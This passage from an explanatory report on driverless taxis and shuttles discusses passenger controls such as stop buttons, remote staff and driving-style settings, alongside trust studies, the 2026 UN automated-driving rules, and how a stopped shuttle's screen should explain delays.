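An intervention can also be reasonable even if it doesn't prevent a crash. A passenger with a bad back who asks the car to take speed bumps more slowly hasn't misjudged its driving, since she would ask a human taxi driver to do the same. The older Delft passengers' discomfort was physical, so a request for a smoother ride would not have been a sign of under-trust either.

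Any added comfort for the passenger has to be worth the delay to her and to the traffic behind. The car also has to ignore her request for gentle braking when a child runs into the road.

### Fear, refusal and the wish to step in

Low trust is under-trust only if the car is more trustworthy than people think. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short driving videos and asked them to imagine being passengers. Fourteen expressed little trust in automated cars. That may have been a fair opinion of the cars of 2020, and we can't infer from it how many of the 14 would have refused a ride.

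Opinions about regulation are even harder to interpret. In the survey reported by The Business Times, 88% of more than 5,000 road users supported tougher road-safety measures, but a person can want stricter rules and still be happy to ride in a robotaxi.

Most of the research on passengers' unease concerns simulated or imagined rides.

| Study | What people experienced | What the researchers found |
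|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Videos, with people imagining they were passengers | 14 of 18 had little trust in automated cars |
| Avgousti | Virtual reality | About seven button presses on a drive that required none |
| Omeiza and colleagues | A driving simulator | The wish to take over averaged 2.79 to 3.87 out of 7, depending on the car's messages |
| Peng and colleagues | A real ride in a van with a hidden driver | Passengers felt psychologically comfortable |

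Only the Delft passengers rode on a real road, with a human secretly driving. They were also much older than the people in the other studies and had volunteered for the ride, so we can't conclude that real rides are less frightening than imagined ones.

Comparing people who have and haven't ridden in robotaxis has a similar problem, because relaxed people are more likely to try one. Suppose a city has 300 residents who are relaxed about robotaxis and 700 who are nervous, and half of the relaxed residents and a tenth of the nervous ones have ridden in one. Then 68% of riders and 19% of non-riders are relaxed, even if no ride has changed anybody's mind.

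Rides probably change some people's minds, since trust in adaptive cruise control rose steeply after a single drive. To find out how many, researchers could recruit people who have never taken a robotaxi, offer free rides to some of them at random, and later survey everyone, including those who got no offer or declined. If half the offers were for a taxi with a stop button and half for one without, comparing how many people accepted each would also show whether the button reduces refusal. This would be better evidence than asking people whether they would like a button.

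### Five ways to deal with a blocked lane

A driverless taxi is carrying a passenger along a street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped in front of it. The taxi is waiting for a gap in the oncoming traffic. It will then take six seconds to cross the centre line, pass the van and pull back in.

| Control | What the passenger can change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or pull-over request | Whether the trip continues | The taxi stops in a dangerous place |
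| Call to remote staff | What she knows, and perhaps how the taxi gets past | Nobody is free to answer |
| Driving style | How long a gap the taxi waits for and how sharply it moves | It waits too long or cuts its safety margin |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Whether it waits, passes or takes another street | She tells it to pass when something is coming |
| Steering and pedals | Everything | She brakes in the oncoming lane |

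If she asks to stop when the taxi is halfway past the van, an immediate stop would leave her facing oncoming traffic. The taxi should finish passing and pull over beyond the van. Even if the taxi is still waiting behind the van, it may be better to pass first so that she doesn't have to get out into a traffic lane. A stop button should only ever stop the car, unlike Avgousti's "Intervene" key, which could make it drive on.

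Remote staff could give her an explanation if she called, and they may be able to help the taxi too. Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl, in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, describe operators who help a stuck vehicle without having to drive it, by giving it waypoints to follow and, where necessary, letting it cross a lane marking. Under the EU definition quoted by DGITM (2024), the transport directorate of a French ministry, a remote intervention operator must not drive the vehicle, and the automation continues to do so.

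Remote staff are cheap because each person can look after several vehicles, but passengers may have to wait for help. Suppose one person covers 20 taxis, and each taxi needs three minutes of help every two hours on average. That makes ten calls and 30 minutes of work an hour, so if calls come at random times, about half will arrive while the staff member is busy. A passenger can wait to find out why the taxi isn't moving, but needs to be able to get out immediately if they smell smoke.

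Driving style can also affect how long the taxi waits behind the van. Say it normally waits for a 9-second gap in oncoming traffic, but waits for 12 seconds in its gentle setting and 8 in its brisk one. If oncoming cars arrive 10 seconds apart, a passenger who chose the gentle setting because she dislikes hard braking will be stuck until the traffic thins out. It would be better to let her choose softer braking without also choosing longer gaps. The brisk setting needs a minimum gap that passengers can't reduce.

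The passenger may have information about the van that the taxi lacks, for example that its driver has just started carrying a piano up to the third floor. This is the best argument for letting her choose the manoeuvre. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) separates tactical functions, such as deciding whether and when to overtake and at what speed, from operational functions, the small continuous changes in steering, braking and acceleration. A passenger could make part of the tactical decision by asking the taxi to pass, and the taxi could choose when. Changing the route is easier still. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that the UN rules treat the choice of destination and route as separate from the driving task.

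With a steering wheel and pedals, she could stop the taxi from pulling out in front of a motorcycle it had failed to detect. None of the other controls is fast enough for that. At 50 km/h, a motorcycle 60 metres away arrives in just over four seconds. She would need to be watching the road, recognise the mistake and brake before the taxi crossed the line. If she braked a second or two later, she might stop it directly in the motorcycle's path.

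Pedals make more sense in a private car that somebody also drives manually, and at low speed. An abrupt stop is usually harmless in a car park but may cause harm in the oncoming lane. The EU regulation covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In one of its test scenarios, a person inside uses the car's controls to override or deactivate the system, and the driving then continues according to a strategy that the manufacturer has declared. If people may stay in the car while it parks, the manufacturer also has to take measures against foreseeable misuse by them.

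Passengers in a driverless taxi should be able to ask it to stop and to call staff, whatever the effect on trust, because they fall ill, change their plans and notice things the car can't detect. Letting them choose the driving style or request a manoeuvre adds little danger as long as the taxi can refuse or delay the request. Preventing crashes is a weak reason to give every passenger a brake pedal, because it would work only if a passenger with no duty to watch the road was watching at the right moment.

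### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists public trust among the rules' aims. The rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that don't.

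*UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, a trade-press article by Holzer, describes the requirement most relevant to passengers: in a driverless vehicle without a driver's seat, they must at least be able to request a stop. The requirements it describes for informing people apply to drivers who have to take over. The vehicle must give them a timely, understandable warning and check that they are ready.

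The word "request" seems to let the manufacturer decide where the vehicle stops. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that when the automation itself begins a stop after leaving its permitted conditions, the vehicle must aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules. The same principle would suit the passenger halfway past the van.

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the drafting, the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring vehicles in use and on the manufacturer's "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. How manufacturers test their controls therefore matters a lot. A frightened passenger may not understand a stop button that waits for a safe place, even though it makes sense to the engineer who designed it. To address this problem, one of the proposals for official guidance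 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, is that the people in user tests should reflect the range of expected users and not just engineers.

The same summaries show that the drafting group has left remote assistance for later, on a list of topics that the original rules don't address. The UN has therefore required a way to request a stop before deciding what remote staff should do. The guidance also deals with vehicles that disrupt traffic unreasonably. Under a British proposal, ordinary behaviour such as slowing down for traffic lights or waiting to turn is acceptable even if other road users have to adapt. Waiting for a gap behind a van probably counts as ordinary behaviour, but a taxi that stopped in its lane every time a nervous passenger pressed a button would be harder to defend.

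Countries still have to apply the rules or write them into national law, as Holzer points out, so passengers may not notice any change for some time.

### When a shuttle stops without warning

Driverless vehicles also stop on their own. According to *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), a German Aerospace Center (DLR) summary of the study by Brandt and colleagues, German law requires a vehicle that can't resolve a situation to stop and wait for remote support. Something as ordinary as leaves on the road can cause such a stop. Passengers then have no driver to ask, and the remote operator may be too busy to reassure them.

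In the study, 49 people aged 20 to 69 looked at pictures online and imagined riding a shuttle through Berlin to visit a friend. On the way, a car blocked the road and the shuttle stopped. Each person saw five versions of the shuttle's screen in random order and rated how well they could understand and predict the vehicle, and how usable the screen was.

| What the screen showed about the stop | Understanding and predictability | Usability |
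|---|---|---|
| No information | 2.78 | 4.29 |
| "Obstacle detected" | 3.39 | 4.91 |
| Also that it had asked for technical assistance | 3.56 | 4.79 |
| Also the expected delay | 3.86 | 5.16 |
| Also the next steps of the remote support | 4.13 | 5.06 |

Giving the cause of the stop improved understanding the most, and it was the only single addition with a statistically significant effect. Adding the request for assistance raised the rating for understanding by only 0.17. When people imagined they were also late for an appointment, they considered the current time, the arrival time and the delay more important. These results suggest that a shuttle's screen should give the cause and the delay before it describes how the remote operation works.

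Every participant saw all five screens and could easily tell which was supposed to be better. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the differences. Participants also didn't risk missing an appointment or getting stuck in a real shuttle.

DLR says in its summary that the information increased confidence in the technology, but the study didn't test whether the information affected trust. Brandt and colleagues more cautiously suggest that passengers who never have to drive may not need to understand a vehicle to trust it, and may rely instead on experience or on their opinion of its developers.

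Passengers also differ in how much explanation they want. Shen and colleagues found that people tended to agree that near-crashes need explaining, but not on whether ordinary driving does. Average ratings of how necessary an explanation was ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 out of 10 across the 38 videos, and aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. An unexpected stop in traffic is probably closer to the top of that range than the bottom, because the passenger may have to decide whether to stay in her seat or get out.

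### Buttons that only reassure

If feeling in control makes people comfortable, an operator could fit a stop button that does nothing. It would cause no crashes or needless stops, and most passengers would never press it. In virtual reality, explanations alone made people feel more in control of a car they couldn't influence, so the feeling doesn't seem to depend on a working control.

Passengers would find out, though. If one in 200 pressed the button, a fleet making 100,000 trips a week would have 500 passengers a week who asked the taxi to stop and found that it kept driving. Many would have pressed the button because they were ill or frightened, and some would tell others.

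Passengers who discovered that a button was fake would have good reason to trust the car less, even if it drove perfectly. They would know that the operator was willing to mislead them about safety, and might wonder what else it had misled them about. In Lee and See's terms, they would have learned about the system's purpose rather than its performance. The closest evidence is from Kaufman and colleagues, who found that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the particular car but hardly affected trust in automated cars in general. A fake button might therefore damage trust in one operator more than trust in the whole industry. However, those explanations were mistaken rather than deceptive, and people may react more strongly to being deceived.

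A control with a small effect doesn't mislead passengers if its label is accurate. For example, a setting described as lengthening the gap to the car in front by half a second is accurately labelled if it does so, even if it reassures passengers more than it protects them. A slider marked "safety" would mislead them if it changed only the colour of the screen.

A working stop button can also seem fake. A passenger who presses it when the taxi is halfway past the van feels the taxi carry on for several seconds and may conclude that the button isn't connected to anything. She might press it again or try to open the door. Since the taxi can't stop immediately, it needs to acknowledge the press right away with a message such as "Stopping after the van".
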